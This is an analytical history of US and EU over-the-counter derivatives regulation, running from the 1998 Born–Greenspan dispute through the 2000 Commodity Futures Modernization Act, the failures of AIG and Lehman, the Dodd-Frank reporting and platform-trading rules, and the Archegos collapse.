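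Born replied that this history was too narrow. By 1998, financial contracts made up almost three-quarters of futures and options trading on exchanges, and Congress had repeatedly amended the law to deal with them. The law also aimed to contain risks to the financial system, make prices transparent and keep the firms in the market sound. She also cited a recent manipulation case in which Sumitomo, a Japanese trading company, had agreed to pay $150 million over its conduct in the copper market. That conduct had involved private derivatives as well as exchange trades.

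Copper is a physical commodity, so that case does not refute Greenspan's point about financial markets. A later case involving LIBOR, a benchmark for interest rates between banks, is stronger evidence against it. Greenspan had cited LIBOR as an example of a rate drawn from a market with virtually unlimited supply. In 2012 the CFTC fined Barclays $200 million for attempting to manipulate it. Barclays did not need to corner a market, because it could submit false figures to the panel that set the rate.

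Greenspan's position had more support on fraud, as GAO's survey had found few complaints from users of ordinary swaps. But a professional firm that protects itself has little reason to consider the damage that its own failure, or a trading partner's, might do to other firms. Greenspan told the committee that derivatives losses would "mushroom" in the next significant downturn, and that no widespread fall in asset prices had tested the parties' risk management since 1994. He nevertheless saw no reason to doubt the market's underlying stability.

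### Existing supervisors

The last claim was that supervising the dealers made regulating the contracts unnecessary. Greenspan's argument relied on the oversight of banks and securities firms, and Summers said most parties were already subject to it.

Born did not dispute this for banks, but she was concerned about the derivatives and participants that fell within the CFTC's exclusive authority. No other federal agency could have regulated them if Congress stopped the CFTC from acting. GAO had warned in 1994 that securities firms and insurers dealt in swaps through affiliates with little or no federal supervision. In its June statement, the SEC confirmed that securities firms were still placing derivatives business in separate, unregistered affiliates, and some of it abroad, to avoid the cost of regulation.

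The claim was therefore true of the banks but not of several of their largest competitors. It also left out the firms that traded with the dealers, such as hedge funds.

### Long-Term Capital Management and the moratorium

Long-Term Capital Management was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for institutions and wealthy people. It borrowed heavily and used private derivatives to make its bets larger. Borrowing on this scale is risky because a fund with $25 of investments for each $1 of its own money loses all of that money if the investments fall by 4%.

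In September 1998, eight weeks after the Senate hearing, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. The Federal Reserve arranged a rescue in which private firms put in $3.6 billion. The fund's counterparties were the kind of professionals Greenspan had described, and none of them could see its contracts with the others. The rescue used no public money, which counts in favour of leaving losses to private creditors. However, careful private parties had let one opaque fund grow so large that the central bank felt it had to organise a rescue.

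The Treasury still supported the standstill. Rubin asked the Working Group's staff to study the fund and its creditors. In the meantime, the Treasury urged Congress to pass Smith's bill, arguing that less legal uncertainty meant less risk to the financial system. It pointed out that the bill would now let the CFTC act in a market emergency, which met one of Born's objections. On 30 September, Smith and Senator Richard Lugar wrote to Rubin asking the group for recommendations on OTC derivatives. Lugar recalled this request when he opened a Senate Agriculture Committee hearing on the results in 2000.

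In October 1998 Congress put a six-month moratorium on CFTC action into a spending bill, which President Clinton signed. According to an accompanying report, Congress wanted to give the Working Group more time to study derivatives and hedge funds. Born left office in June 1999, after the moratorium expired.

The participants have since given different explanations for the resistance. Rubin told the commission Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis that he had not opposed regulating derivatives, but that the industry's opposition was insurmountable. The Columbia Journalism Review quotes him as saying, when asked why he had not pursued stricter capital requirements instead, that there was "no political reality of getting it done" amid the Asian and Brazilian crises. He also called Born's approach strident. Born thought that some of her opponents objected to regulation on principle and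 that others wanted to keep the large banks happy. All of them were speaking after the crisis, with reputations to defend. The notes from April 1998 bear out Rubin's claim that he accepted the substance of the CFTC's concerns, which makes it harder to explain why he offered no other way to address them after blocking Born's proposal.

### The two reports of 1999

In its April 1999 report on Long-Term Capital Management, the Working Group suggested modest reforms but did not call for more oversight of derivatives or for direct regulation of hedge funds.

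While officials were drafting it, Douglas Elmendorf, an economist at the Council of Economic Advisers, advised them to stress that financial innovation had made the existing rules inadequate. He wrote that he was not sure how much this explained, but that the argument was convenient because "it absolves us of regulating badly in the past". Innovation does outrun rules, but the memo is a reason for caution about this pacing problem as an explanation, because officials who have chosen not to act can also use it as an excuse.

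The report on OTC derivatives followed in November. By then Summers was Treasury Secretary and the CFTC had a new chairman, and the Working Group's recommendations were unanimous. In its letter to Congress, the group listed four aims: legal certainty and room for electronic trading, lower risk to the financial system through properly regulated clearing, protection for small customers against dishonest currency dealers, and continued American leadership in the market. For the first aim, it recommended excluding many financial derivatives from the CFTC's oversight.

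Born had wanted to explore clearing and electronic trading too, and the report went further than her release by recommending both. But it concluded that the CFTC should have no say over most privately traded financial derivatives, which would rule out CFTC requirements on registration, capital and reporting for them.

The futures exchanges objected that the plan favoured their competitors. In a joint statement, three of them agreed that Congress should end the legal uncertainty but called for even-handed treatment of exchanges and the private market (*CME, CBOT, NYMEX Respond To Report Of President's Working Group*, Mondo Visione, 1999).

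### What the 2000 act excluded

Congress passed the *Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* in December as part of another spending bill, and Clinton signed it on 21 December. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)*, calls its changes the most sweeping in derivatives law since 1974 and says that they generally followed the Working Group's report. For the private market, the main provisions were these:

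- **Financial derivatives.** Futures law no longer covered contracts on interest rates, currencies, credit risk and similar financial measures if both parties were large or professional and they traded off an exchange.
- **Other swaps.** The same exclusion applied to individually negotiated swaps between such parties on anything except farm products.
- **Energy and metals.** Private contracts on these commodities received a broad exemption, although the CFTC kept some powers against fraud and manipulation. The Working Group had confined its recommended exclusion to financial derivatives.
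- **Swaps on securities.** These were not securities for regulatory purposes. The SEC could pursue fraud, manipulation and insider trading in them, but it could not require dealers to register them or impose reporting and record-keeping rules as a precaution.
- **Clearing.** Clearing houses could now handle private derivatives under a federal regulator's supervision. Nobody had to use one.

Another provision directly addressed the fear that had driven the dispute by ensuring that a contract between eligible parties would not become void merely because it failed to meet the conditions of an exemption. Congress could have passed that provision alone, which would have removed most of the danger Summers had described and left the CFTC free to set conditions for new swaps.

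The act also preempted state and local gaming and bucket-shop laws for the contracts that it excluded or exempted, though general state laws against fraud still applied. Many states prohibit gambling contracts and bucket shops, which are businesses that take customers' bets on prices without making any real trade. A swap that pays cash according to a price can look like such a bet, so a losing party might have asked a state court to void it. Federal law already protected swaps from these state laws if they met the CFTC's exemptions, but Born had pointed out in 1998 that any swap outside the exemptions lost the protection.

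The act ended the CFTC's powers against fraud in the excluded swaps. It also left any tightening of the rules to Congress, an arrangement the agency had opposed in 1997. The CFTC now needed new legislation even to require a report on an excluded swap.

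## 2001 to 2008: growth under the exemption and the part derivatives played in the crisis

### How the market grew

At the end of 2000, days after President Clinton signed the act that put most private derivatives outside the CFTC's authority, the notional amount of OTC derivatives worldwide was $95.2 trillion. By June 2008 it was $672.6 trillion. The Project On Government Oversight quotes both totals from the report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the 2008 crisis. The Bank for International Settlements' *OTC derivatives market activity in the first half of 2008* (2008) first put the June 2008 total at $683.7 trillion.

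The commission's figures imply growth of about 30% a year. The market probably grew faster before the act, since ISDA's surveys for 1994 to 1997, which covered fewer products, imply about 45% a year. Congress therefore did not start the boom, although it took power away from the agency that might have set conditions on it. *Securitization and Derivatives*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, also points to other causes. International capital rules let banks hold less capital if they hedged their risks with derivatives. A change to US bankruptcy law let a firm end its derivatives contracts with a bankrupt party and seize the collateral at once, which other creditors could not do.

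These totals are a poor guide to where the danger lay. Interest rate contracts made up $64.7 trillion of the total at the end of 2000, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) report *Slowdown of the global OTC derivatives market in the second half* (2001). The market for credit default swaps was still small. ISDA surveys cited in GAO's *Credit Derivatives* (2007) put their notional amount at nearly $1 trillion at the end of 2001 and over $34 trillion at the end of 2006. Official statistics lagged behind this growth. The BIS survey for the end of 2000 did not identify credit derivatives, although market sources were already reporting rapid growth. The BIS first published figures on credit default swaps in December 2004.

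Part of this growth was in trades that offset one another. The notional amount of credit default swaps fell 26.9% in the second half of 2008, and the Bank for International Settlements' *OTC derivatives market activity in the second half of 2008* (2009) attributes the fall partly to firms netting their contracts against each other.

Sellers of credit default swaps also escaped insurance law. State regulators require insurers to hold reserves against the policies they sell, and only someone with a stake in the insured property can buy a policy. New York's insurance department had decided that "naked" credit default swaps were not insurance, so neither rule applied to them.

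### The 2005 backlog

Trading in credit default swaps soon grew faster than dealers could process the paperwork. After a trade, one party sends the other a written confirmation of the terms, which the other checks and signs. In credit derivatives, staff did much of this by fax. Large dealers averaged 644 trades a week in 2004 and 1,450 in 2005. GAO found that by the end of September 2005, the 14 largest dealers had 153,860 unconfirmed trades, more than they made in a month, and that 63% of these were over 30 days old.

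Hedge funds added to the delays in confirming trades. A fund that wanted to leave a five-year contract early could pay the original dealer a termination fee, but it was cheaper to transfer its side of the trade to another firm. The standard contract required the original dealer's consent to a transfer, but funds often went ahead without it, and dealers accepted this afterwards because they were competing for the funds' business. A dealer might discover a transfer only when a quarterly payment arrived from a different firm. In September 2005, transfers made up 13% of the dealers' trades but 40% of the confirmations that were more than 30 days late.

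A dealer that does not know its counterparty cannot properly measure what it could lose. An official at the British regulator called the backlog "an accident waiting to happen". The worst time to discover errors would be after the default of a company on which many firms had traded protection. When Delphi, a maker of car parts, went bankrupt in 2005, it had $5.2 billion of bonds and loans outstanding, while the credit derivatives on that debt had an estimated notional amount of $28 billion.

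A dealer could not stop the unapproved transfers on its own, because its customers would have gone to a more permissive rival. US bank examiners had known of backlogs at individual banks since late 2003, and the SEC had known of the problem since late 2004, but no regulator oversaw all the dealers or knew the size of the whole backlog.

On 15 September 2005 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought the dealers together with their American and foreign supervisors. Less than three weeks later the dealers committed to reducing the backlog by fixed dates, confirming more trades electronically, making sure that every party consented to a transfer, and giving regulators monthly data. The bank published these commitments in its *Statement Regarding Developments in the Credit Derivatives Markets* (2005).

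Staff from pairs of dealers met and compared their trades until they had reconciled nearly all of them. ISDA wrote a protocol under which anyone transferring a trade had to ask first. Some funds hesitated to sign because they feared slow replies, so the major dealers promised to answer within two hours. By the end of November, 2,000 firms had signed. By October 2006 the dealers had cut the number of confirmations more than 30 days late by 94%, from 97,650 to 5,558, even though they were trading more. In November 2006 the Depository Trust and Clearing Corporation, which ran the main electronic confirmation system, opened a central database of the contracts, and the dealers started adding their existing trades to it.

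The supervisors needed no new law because each already had power over some of the dealers. The dealers wanted a solution too, but none could impose one alone, and anyone could check progress by counting unconfirmed trades. The main repair took only 13 months after the New York Fed called the meeting, but bank examiners had first noticed the problem nearly two years before that.

Dealers also struggled to sustain the improvement as trading grew. The average backlog rose from 5.5 days' business in 2006 to 6.6 in 2007, according to an ISDA survey reported in *Derivatives processing backlogs worsen*, an article in the trade publication *Risk*. The data company Markit added the dealers' figures together before passing them on, to keep each firm's business confidential. Regulators could see from the new data how many trades lacked paperwork, but not who had sold protection to whom. The 14 dealers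 were nine banks and five securities firms, and did not include the insurer AIG.

### How AIG failed

AIG's derivatives unit, AIG Financial Products, had sold protection on about half a trillion dollars of debt. Roughly $79 billion of this protection covered mortgage-related securities, and that part ruined it. These securities were largely collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool debts, here mostly backed by property, and pay the income to investors in order of priority.

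AIG collected fees for this protection and made no provision for losses. Neither its customers nor any regulator required it to post initial margin. The unit's managers assumed that AIG would always be as creditworthy as it had been when the business started in 1987.

AIG's contracts allowed customers to demand collateral later if the protected securities lost value or a rating agency downgraded AIG. Suppose AIG had protected a $100 million security and did not have to post collateral for the first $4 million of any fall in price while its rating stayed high. If the price fell to $90 million, AIG would have to post $6 million. If an agency then downgraded AIG and the allowance disappeared, AIG would have to post another $4 million at once, even though the security had lost no more value and nobody had defaulted.

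AIG had prepared for neither event. Its models estimated the likelihood of defaults, and it did not apply effective models of collateral calls until the second half of 2007, long after it had sold the swaps, according to press reporting reproduced in *The Fall of AIG* on the blog Crossing Wall Street. As house prices fell, the securities lost value and customers demanded more and more collateral. The rating agencies downgraded AIG on 15 September 2008, the day the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, and AIG could not find the cash to meet the new calls. The Federal Reserve rescued it the next day, and the government ultimately committed more than $180 billion.

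AIG was short of cash and had also made bad bets. In *AIG in Hindsight*, McDonald and Paulson (2015) examined the later record of the securities and found real write-downs. They rejected the claim that there was nothing fundamentally wrong with the swaps, which Joseph Cassano, who had run the derivatives unit, had made in testimony recounted by the Lowy Institute. Some observers had at first blamed only the cash shortage. In December 2008, Econlib suggested that the swaps might end up losing nothing and that the downgrade had brought the company down.

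McDonald and Paulson also found that the swaps caused only part of AIG's losses. AIG's life insurance companies lent out their bonds for cash, which AIG invested in mortgage securities. This business lost at least $21 billion, compared with more than $30 billion on the swaps, and it threatened the life insurers' solvency. A good part of AIG's losses therefore came from companies that state insurance regulators had ample authority to supervise.

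The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency, also supervised the group as a whole because AIG owned a savings bank. AIG still held no reserves against its swaps, even though it had the kind of federal supervisor that insurers' affiliates had lacked in 1994.

AIG's bankruptcy might not have ruined its customers. By 16 September its swaps on CDOs had lost about $33.9 billion, and AIG had already posted $22.4 billion of collateral. That left $11.5 billion uncovered, and each of the largest customers had an exposure of less than 10% of its equity capital. Those firms could probably have absorbed the direct loss in normal times, but in September 2008 officials feared that one failure would set off others.

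### Lehman's contracts

AIG had mainly sold protection, so its swaps lost money when the mortgage securities fell in value. Lehman was a dealer, with contracts on both sides of the market. Because of netting and collateral, outsiders could tell almost nothing from the notional total about who would lose money if Lehman failed.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reports that a month before Lehman's bankruptcy, the New York Fed was still trying to find out what exposures the firm's derivatives had created. Lehman's trading partners could calculate their own positions, but nobody could know the total of net claims until those partners had ended their contracts, valued them and subtracted what they owed. In the meantime, each bank had to treat any other bank as a possible casualty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Derivatives Regulation and Legislation Through the 111th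 Congress*, this lack of transparency appears to have worsened fears of losses and made banks less willing to lend. The caution is justified because banks had many other reasons to stop lending at the time, including doubts about each other's mortgage holdings.

### The dispute over causes

A majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which included Brooksley Born, concluded that OTC derivatives "contributed significantly to this crisis". It called the 2000 act a key turning point and described three ways in which derivatives did harm:

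1. Credit default swaps encouraged investors to buy mortgage securities by protecting them against losses, which kept money flowing into risky home loans.
2. Swaps made synthetic CDOs possible. An ordinary CDO holds bonds or loans, while a synthetic one holds swaps that refer to them, so investors could place many bets on the same mortgages.
3. When house prices fell, AIG could not pay, and millions of contracts between large firms, which outsiders could not see, added to the panic.

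Four commissioners dissented. Peter Wallison wrote alone, and Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas wrote together. The joint *Dissenting Statement* (Hennessey, 2011) objects to explanations that rest on a single cause, such as unregulated derivatives, housing policy, monetary policy or greed. The majority itself cited several causes. It described the collapse of the housing bubble as the spark and also blamed excessive borrowing, short-term funding, poor management and the credit rating agencies. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much weight derivatives deserve.

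Steven Kohlhagen, a former Wall Street derivatives executive, told the commission that interest rate and currency derivatives, which made up most of the market, did not cause, amplify or materially spread the crisis (Kohlhagen 2010). He had worked in the business he was defending, but his claim about causes fits the evidence. AIG's $79 billion exposure was about 0.01% of the world's notional total in June 2008. Most of the sevenfold growth that critics of the 2000 act cite was in contracts that did not start the crisis.

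Those contracts could still have spread the crisis. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act*, dealing in derivatives was not generally the direct source of the dealers' weakness. But all the major dealers came under stress, and the failure of one would have nullified trillions of dollars' worth of contracts and exposed its customers to sudden losses. A company with a sensible interest rate swap could have lost its protection because its dealer had invested badly in mortgages. In the report's view, the whole market was about to collapse without federal intervention.

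A broader objection is that deregulation had little to do with the crisis. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that the number of US financial regulations rose steadily after 1999, and it blames the government for directing financial markets and promising to absorb private losses. The total number of rules doesn't show whether deregulation mattered, because Congress had removed nearly all of the rules for over-the-counter derivatives. The argument about government guarantees is more serious. The majority considered a version of it and found that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies with implicit government backing, had contributed to the crisis but were not a primary cause. Their mortgage securities had essentially kept their value.

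The majority's case on synthetic CDOs is also weaker than it first appears. Every dollar one party lost on these bets went to another, so the bets did not themselves destroy wealth the way a defaulted mortgage does. They did harm because the losses fell heavily on a few large firms with little capital to absorb them. Bad lending and heavy borrowing would probably have caused a severe crisis without any swaps, but derivatives made it worse by concentrating losses and making them harder to trace.

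### Could the 1998 questions have made a difference?

Phil Angelides, the commission's chairman, said at a hearing on derivatives that the financial system would have been safer if Born had prevailed (Angelides, 2010). Others who had been in office at the time were less sure. Greenspan told the commission that credit default swaps were a small part of the market when Congress debated derivatives in the 1990s. Summers said that the risks could not necessarily have been foreseen, although he agreed that by 2008 the rules were "manifestly inadequate".

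AIG's mortgage swaps came years after the CFTC asked its questions in 1998, so the answers could not have revealed them. The questions could still have led to a rule that covered those swaps, because the CFTC had promised to exempt only existing contracts from any new restriction. If the CFTC had adopted a general rule on swap dealers by 2001 and Congress had let it stand, the rule could have been in force before AIG sold most of its protection.

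A clearing requirement would probably not have covered AIG's mortgage swaps, because a clearing house needs contracts it can price every day and these were hard to value. Mandatory reporting would have done more, since a regulator with a record of trades could have seen that AIG had sold protection on half a trillion dollars of debt. The regulator would still have had to recognise the danger in securities that the rating agencies considered very safe.

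A capital or reserve requirement would have had a more direct effect. The CFTC had said it expected to defer to other regulators with adequate programmes, but no such programme covered AIG's derivatives unit in 1998. A 10% reserve requirement on the mortgage swaps would have made AIG set aside $7.9 billion, less than a quarter of what the swaps had lost by the time of the rescue. The main benefit would have been to give AIG a reason to sell less protection earlier on, because of the cost of the reserve.

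There are good reasons to doubt that the CFTC would have got that far. Its authority over swaps on credit risk was uncertain, and Born's successor supported the 1999 recommendation to remove most financial derivatives from the agency's jurisdiction. Agencies also don't always use the authority they have. The Federal Reserve could have set stricter standards for mortgage lending but did not, which the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission regarded as the prime example of a missed opportunity.

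None of this would have stopped the housing bubble or the losses from AIG's securities lending. It is easier to argue that Congress should have left the CFTC its power to set conditions than that the agency would have written the right rule in 1998. Regulators had several years to change their minds as credit default swaps grew more than thirtyfold between 2001 and 2006, but the CFTC could do little without a new law. In 2009, after the rescue, GAO told Congress that no single regulator had authority over all the participants in the market, and that the SEC and the CFTC still could not regulate credit default swaps broadly as financial products.

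## Since 2009: trade reporting, platform trading and what regulators could then see

### The G20 commitments and the laws that carried them out

In September 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, met in Pittsburgh and agreed on four changes to the private, or over-the-counter (OTC), derivatives market. By the end of 2012, standardised contracts were to trade on exchanges or electronic platforms and go through central counterparties, clearing houses that become the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. Parties were to report their contracts to trade repositories, databases that regulators can inspect. Contracts that stayed outside central clearing were to carry higher capital requirements. The reporting commitment applied to OTC contracts generally (Hamilton 2009, *G-20 Calls for Broad Financial Regulatory Reform*), so it included the custom contracts that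 no clearing house would accept.

In the United States, Title VII of the Dodd-Frank Act put these commitments into law and reversed most of the exclusions of 2000. It gave the CFTC authority over most swaps, including those on interest rates, currencies and broad market indexes. It gave the SEC authority over security-based swaps, which depend on the shares or debt of one company or a small group of companies. The European Union passed the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) in 2012 and dealt with platform trading in a later law, the Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation (MiFIR).

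| Duty | Law | Enacted | First in operation | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of most swaps, US | Dodd-Frank | 21 July 2010 | 31 December 2012 | 2.4 |
| Reporting of security-based swaps, US | Dodd-Frank | 21 July 2010 | 8 November 2021 | 11.3 |
| Reporting, EU | EMIR | 4 July 2012 | 12 February 2014 | 1.6 |
| Platform trading, US | Dodd-Frank | 21 July 2010 | 15 February 2014 | 3.6 |
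| Platform trading, EU | MiFIR | 15 May 2014 | 3 January 2018 | 3.6 |
| Central clearing, US | Dodd-Frank | 21 July 2010 | 11 March 2013 | 2.6 |
| Central clearing, EU | EMIR | 4 July 2012 | 21 June 2016 | 4.0 |
| Margin on uncleared swaps, US | Dodd-Frank | 21 July 2010 | 1 September 2016 | 6.1 |
| Margin on uncleared swaps, EU | EMIR | 4 July 2012 | 4 February 2017 | 4.6 |

Some of the delay arose because one rule depended on another. The CFTC's *Swap Data Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2012) came out in January 2012, but reporting could not start until 60 days after the agencies published final definitions of "swap" and "swap dealer". Dealers began reporting interest rate and credit swaps on 31 December 2012. They added equity, currency and commodity swaps on 28 February 2013, according to a reminder from the CFTC (2013). Everyone else was due to start that April, though the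 agency gave non-financial companies until July or August.

The SEC took far longer. It adopted its reporting rules in 2015 and added to them in 2016, but they had no fixed start date. Reporting would begin six months after the first repository registered or one month after dealers had to register, whichever was later. In 2019 the SEC decided to let firms follow the CFTC's reporting rules in place of many of its own, while the CFTC was preparing to rewrite its rules. The SEC (2021) approved the first repository in May 2021, nearly eleven years after Congress ordered the reporting.

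### How a trade is reported

In the United States, one side is responsible for reporting each trade. When a dealer trades with an ordinary customer, the dealer reports. Two dealers have to agree which of them will report, and SEC staff warn in *Frequently Asked Questions on Regulation SBSR* (2021) that they may not both report instead. In the European Union both sides normally report, and the repositories try to match the two versions.

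When a trade is cleared, the clearing house replaces the original contract with two new ones, one with each party. A single trade therefore produces three records, and anyone calculating the size of the market has to know that they belong together and that the original contract no longer exists.

Under the CFTC's rules, a party must report a swap as soon as practicable after agreeing it. The SEC's own rule allows 24 hours, but firms that use the CFTC's rules for security-based swaps may not delay a report to use that time. European firms have until the next working day. In the United States, repositories then publish the price and size of each trade without the parties' names. They cap the published size of large trades so that competitors cannot easily work out who is trading. A large security-based credit swap on a single company appears as "$5 million or more", whatever its actual size.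 Regulators can see the names and the full amount.

A US report can have up to 128 fields, and a European one has had 203 since April 2024. They cover the parties, the product, the notional amount, the price, the dates and later events such as an early termination. Three of the fields are codes that make it possible to combine reports:

- The legal entity identifier (LEI) is a code for a firm. Without it, a regulator has to guess whether two similar names belong to the same company.
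- The unique product identifier (UPI) is a code for a type of contract. US dealers began to use it for interest rate, currency, credit and equity swaps in January 2024.
- The unique transaction identifier (UTI) is a code for one trade, which every report about that trade should carry.

Suppose Dealer A has sold $100 million of protection on a company to Fund B and bought $80 million of protection on the same company from Bank C. If the company defaults and its debt turns out to be worthless, Dealer A loses $20 million. Now suppose that Bank C reports its trade as well, under its own code:

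| Trade code | Seller of protection | Buyer of protection | Notional amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-001 | Dealer A | Fund B | $100 million |
| A-002 | Bank C | Dealer A | $80 million |
| C-517 | Bank C | Dealer A | $80 million |

The total is now $260 million, although the true figure is $180 million. The error in Dealer A's position is worse. Dealer A appears to have bought $160 million of protection and sold $100 million. A regulator would therefore expect it to gain $60 million from a default, when it would really lose $20 million. A computer could discard one of the last two records if they had the same trade code. If Bank C's report also gave Dealer A a different name, the extra protection would appear to belong to another firm.

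*Centralized Trading, Transparency and Interest Rate Swap Market Liquidity* (Benos, Payne and Vasios, 2018), a study of trading costs, combined records from the London Clearing House with public reports from a US repository. The clearing house produced a separate report for each side of a trade, and some trades appeared in both sources. The researchers removed the duplicates, matching records across the two sources by contract terms. They also excluded reports with interest rates more than 5% away from that day's market rate. This left 628,896 reports on $58.17 trillion of swaps. Matching by terms is a reasonable way to study average costs, but it can mistake two separate trades with the same terms for one. That error is more serious when a regulator is measuring what a particular firm owes.

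### The London Whale and the quality of the data

In early 2012 a JPMorgan trading unit in London built huge positions in credit default swaps on indexes of companies. Other traders noticed how much it was moving prices and nicknamed the trader responsible the London Whale. The press reported on the positions that April, and the bank eventually lost about $6.2 billion.

Nearly a year later, in March 2013, CFTC commissioner Scott O'Malia told a conference that the agency's staff "cannot find the London Whale in the current data files". JPMorgan had built the position before reporting became compulsory and had since closed much of it, so the remark is weak evidence about what regulators could have seen in 2012. But it is good evidence that, when he spoke, they could not use the new reports to pick out such a position, which was one of the main purposes of collecting them.

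O'Malia (2013), in *CFTC's Implementation of Dodd-Frank*, blamed how the agency had written its rules. It had told firms what to report without specifying a format, so more than 70 dealers were sending data in more than 70 formats. Each swap came with over a thousand data fields, many of them empty, and the CFTC's programs crashed when staff tried to load the files. O'Malia had criticized the agency's rule-making and had an interest in showing that it was rushed, but he was admitting specific problems with his own agency's systems. In March 2014, according to WatersTechnology's *CFTC Unable to Perform "Basic" Analysis of Swap Data*, he said the CFTC still could not use the repositories to measure risk exposures.

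Better records of some of these contracts already existed. The database dealers set up in 2006, after the confirmation backlog, recorded the price and parties for each credit default swap. By 2014 it covered about 90% of the notional amount traded. Biswas, Nikolova and Stahel (2014), two of whom worked for US financial authorities, used it in *The Transaction Costs of Trading Corporate Credit* to estimate the cost of trading 851 contracts. The industry also used this single database to run its own business, which gave dealers a reason to keep their entries accurate. The new repositories, by contrast, started with reports that firms produced only because the law required them.

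In 2020 the CFTC rewrote its reporting rules and added a technical specification that defined each field. Until the changes took effect in 2022, repositories had some discretion over the data they accepted, so their records did not match one another. In Europe, the two parties' reports of a trade should agree, but the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) found in its reviews that many reports still could not be matched, and that others arrived late or lacked an up-to-date valuation.

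In June 2026 the two American agencies, the CFTC and SEC, were still not satisfied with the data. Their *Joint Request for Comment on Swap and Security-Based Swap Data Reporting* (2026) says that the complexity of the rules may have contributed "significantly" to inaccurate, incomplete and late data. The agencies want to simplify reporting, so they have a reason to stress its faults. They gave no error rates and asked the public to supply some. After more than 13 years of reporting, they had published no figure showing how much the data had improved since O'Malia's speech.

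### What platform trading did to prices

Customers benefited from the reforms sooner than regulators did. Before 2013, a company that wanted a swap would usually ask one dealer for a price, then perhaps another. Dodd-Frank moved the most heavily traded swaps onto swap execution facilities, which are electronic platforms with two ways to trade. One is an order book, where anyone can post an offer and anyone else can accept it. The other is a request for quotes, which the customer at first had to send to at least two dealers at once and, from October 2014, to at least three. The dealers cannot see each other's quotes, so they have a reason to offer a good price straight away.

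Platforms opened in October 2013, and from February 2014 "US persons" had to use them for certain contracts. That category included foreign entities with an American guarantor. Because the rule applied only to US persons, Benos and colleagues compared dollar swaps with euro swaps. US persons were involved in most trading of dollar swaps, while about 80% of trading in euro swaps was between parties outside the United States. If compulsory platform trading lowered costs, they should have fallen more for dollar swaps than for euro swaps.

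Their main measure was price dispersion, or how far the day's trades were from a benchmark price:

dispersion = √[ Σ (Vₖ/V) × ((Pₖ − m)/m)² ]

Here Pₖ is the interest rate in trade k, Vₖ is the size of the trade, V is the day's total volume and m is the benchmark. If a dealer makes two trades of equal size at 2.02% and 1.98% on a day when the benchmark is 2.00%, each rate differs from the benchmark by 1% of the benchmark's value, and the dispersion is 1%. A wide spread of prices suggests that some customers are getting bad deals.

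Dispersion in dollar swaps fell by between 12% and 19% relative to euro swaps. The researchers estimate that this saved customers $3 million to $6 million a day. Customers were signing about $25 billion of these swaps a day, with an average life of seven years and an average fixed rate of 1.7%, so they were committing to about $2.9 billion in fixed payments each day. The saving was between 0.1% and 0.2% of that amount.

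Competition is a likely reason. The share of customers who traded with only one dealer fell from about 28% before the mandate to 8% afterwards. The most active American customers increased the number of dealers they used by about 17%, while other groups showed no significant increase.

The platforms proposed which contracts the duty should cover, and they picked ones that already traded heavily, so the comparison does not cleanly isolate the duty's effect. This is less of a problem for the comparison with euro swaps, which were just as heavily traded. When Benos and colleagues compared the covered contracts with other dollar swaps, the results were weaker, and two of the five measures showed no significant difference. Benos and colleagues suggest that lower prices for a ten-year swap also pulled down the price of a nine-year one, which would hide part of the effect.

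Publishing prices seems to have helped too. In *Does Dodd-Frank affect OTC transaction costs and liquidity?*, Loon and Zhong (2016) found that trading conditions for credit default swaps on indexes improved after repositories began to publish trades. But compulsory clearing started only ten weeks after public reporting, so it is harder to say how much each reform contributed.

Other research suggests limits to these gains. *Swap trading after Dodd-Frank* (Zhu, 2021) examined messages on the two largest customer platforms for index credit default swaps and found that a typical customer still contacted few dealers. Biswas and colleagues found that swaps on single companies, which had no compulsory platform trading or real-time price reports, were already cheap to trade. Customers typically paid 0.14% of the notional amount, compared with 0.12% for trades between dealers. They concluded that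 more transparency might bring little benefit in a market of large institutions.

The study of interest rate swaps also provides some of the evidence missing in 1998, when Summers and Greenspan warned that regulation would push derivatives business abroad. After platforms opened, trades between American and foreign parties fell from about 20% of euro swap volume to 5%. Banks with desks on both sides of the Atlantic avoided the rules by relocating trades, as Kane described. They moved trades with other dealers from their US desks to their foreign ones, mostly in Europe, and the foreign desks' share of such trades rose from 75% to 95%.

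The warning was only partly right. Dollar swaps did not move, because too many of the parties were American, and customers trading euro swaps showed no sign of avoiding the platforms. Benos and colleagues think the dealers may have wanted to keep control over whom they traded with, which would make it harder for new competitors to enter the market. In that case, dealers moved the business to escape competition, and matching rules in Europe were a better response than weaker rules in the United States. Europe introduced its own platform duty in January 2018.

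### Archegos and the nickel market

Lower trading costs do not help a regulator find a dangerous position. In March 2021 Archegos Capital Management, which invested the fortune of the trader Bill Hwang, collapsed and cost its banks more than $10 billion, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse.

Archegos had used total return swaps to bet on the shares of a few companies. In these swaps, the bank pays the customer any rise in a share's price, and the customer pays the bank any fall plus a financing charge. The bank usually buys the shares to protect itself. Archegos gained or lost as if it owned the shares, but because the banks were the legal owners, it did not have to make the public disclosures required of an investor with more than 5% of a company. At its peak, Archegos had about $36 billion of its own money and positions worth about $160 billion.

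Archegos spread its positions over several banks, and none of them could see its contracts with the others, as had happened with Long-Term Capital Management in 1998. When some of the underlying shares fell in March 2021, Archegos could not meet its margin calls. The banks all had the same shares to sell, and those that sold first lost little.

The swaps were security-based, and US reporting of such swaps began on 8 November 2021, more than seven months after the collapse. If the SEC's rules had been in force, its staff could in principle have used Archegos's identifier to add up its contracts with every reporting dealer, though it is less certain that they would have done so in time. European authorities were already receiving reports of some of Archegos's trades under EMIR, but nobody acted on them before the collapse. ESMA used them afterwards to trace how Archegos's positions had grown.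 Even a regulator that found the position might have struggled to judge its risk, since trade reports do not show how much cash a fund has to meet margin calls.

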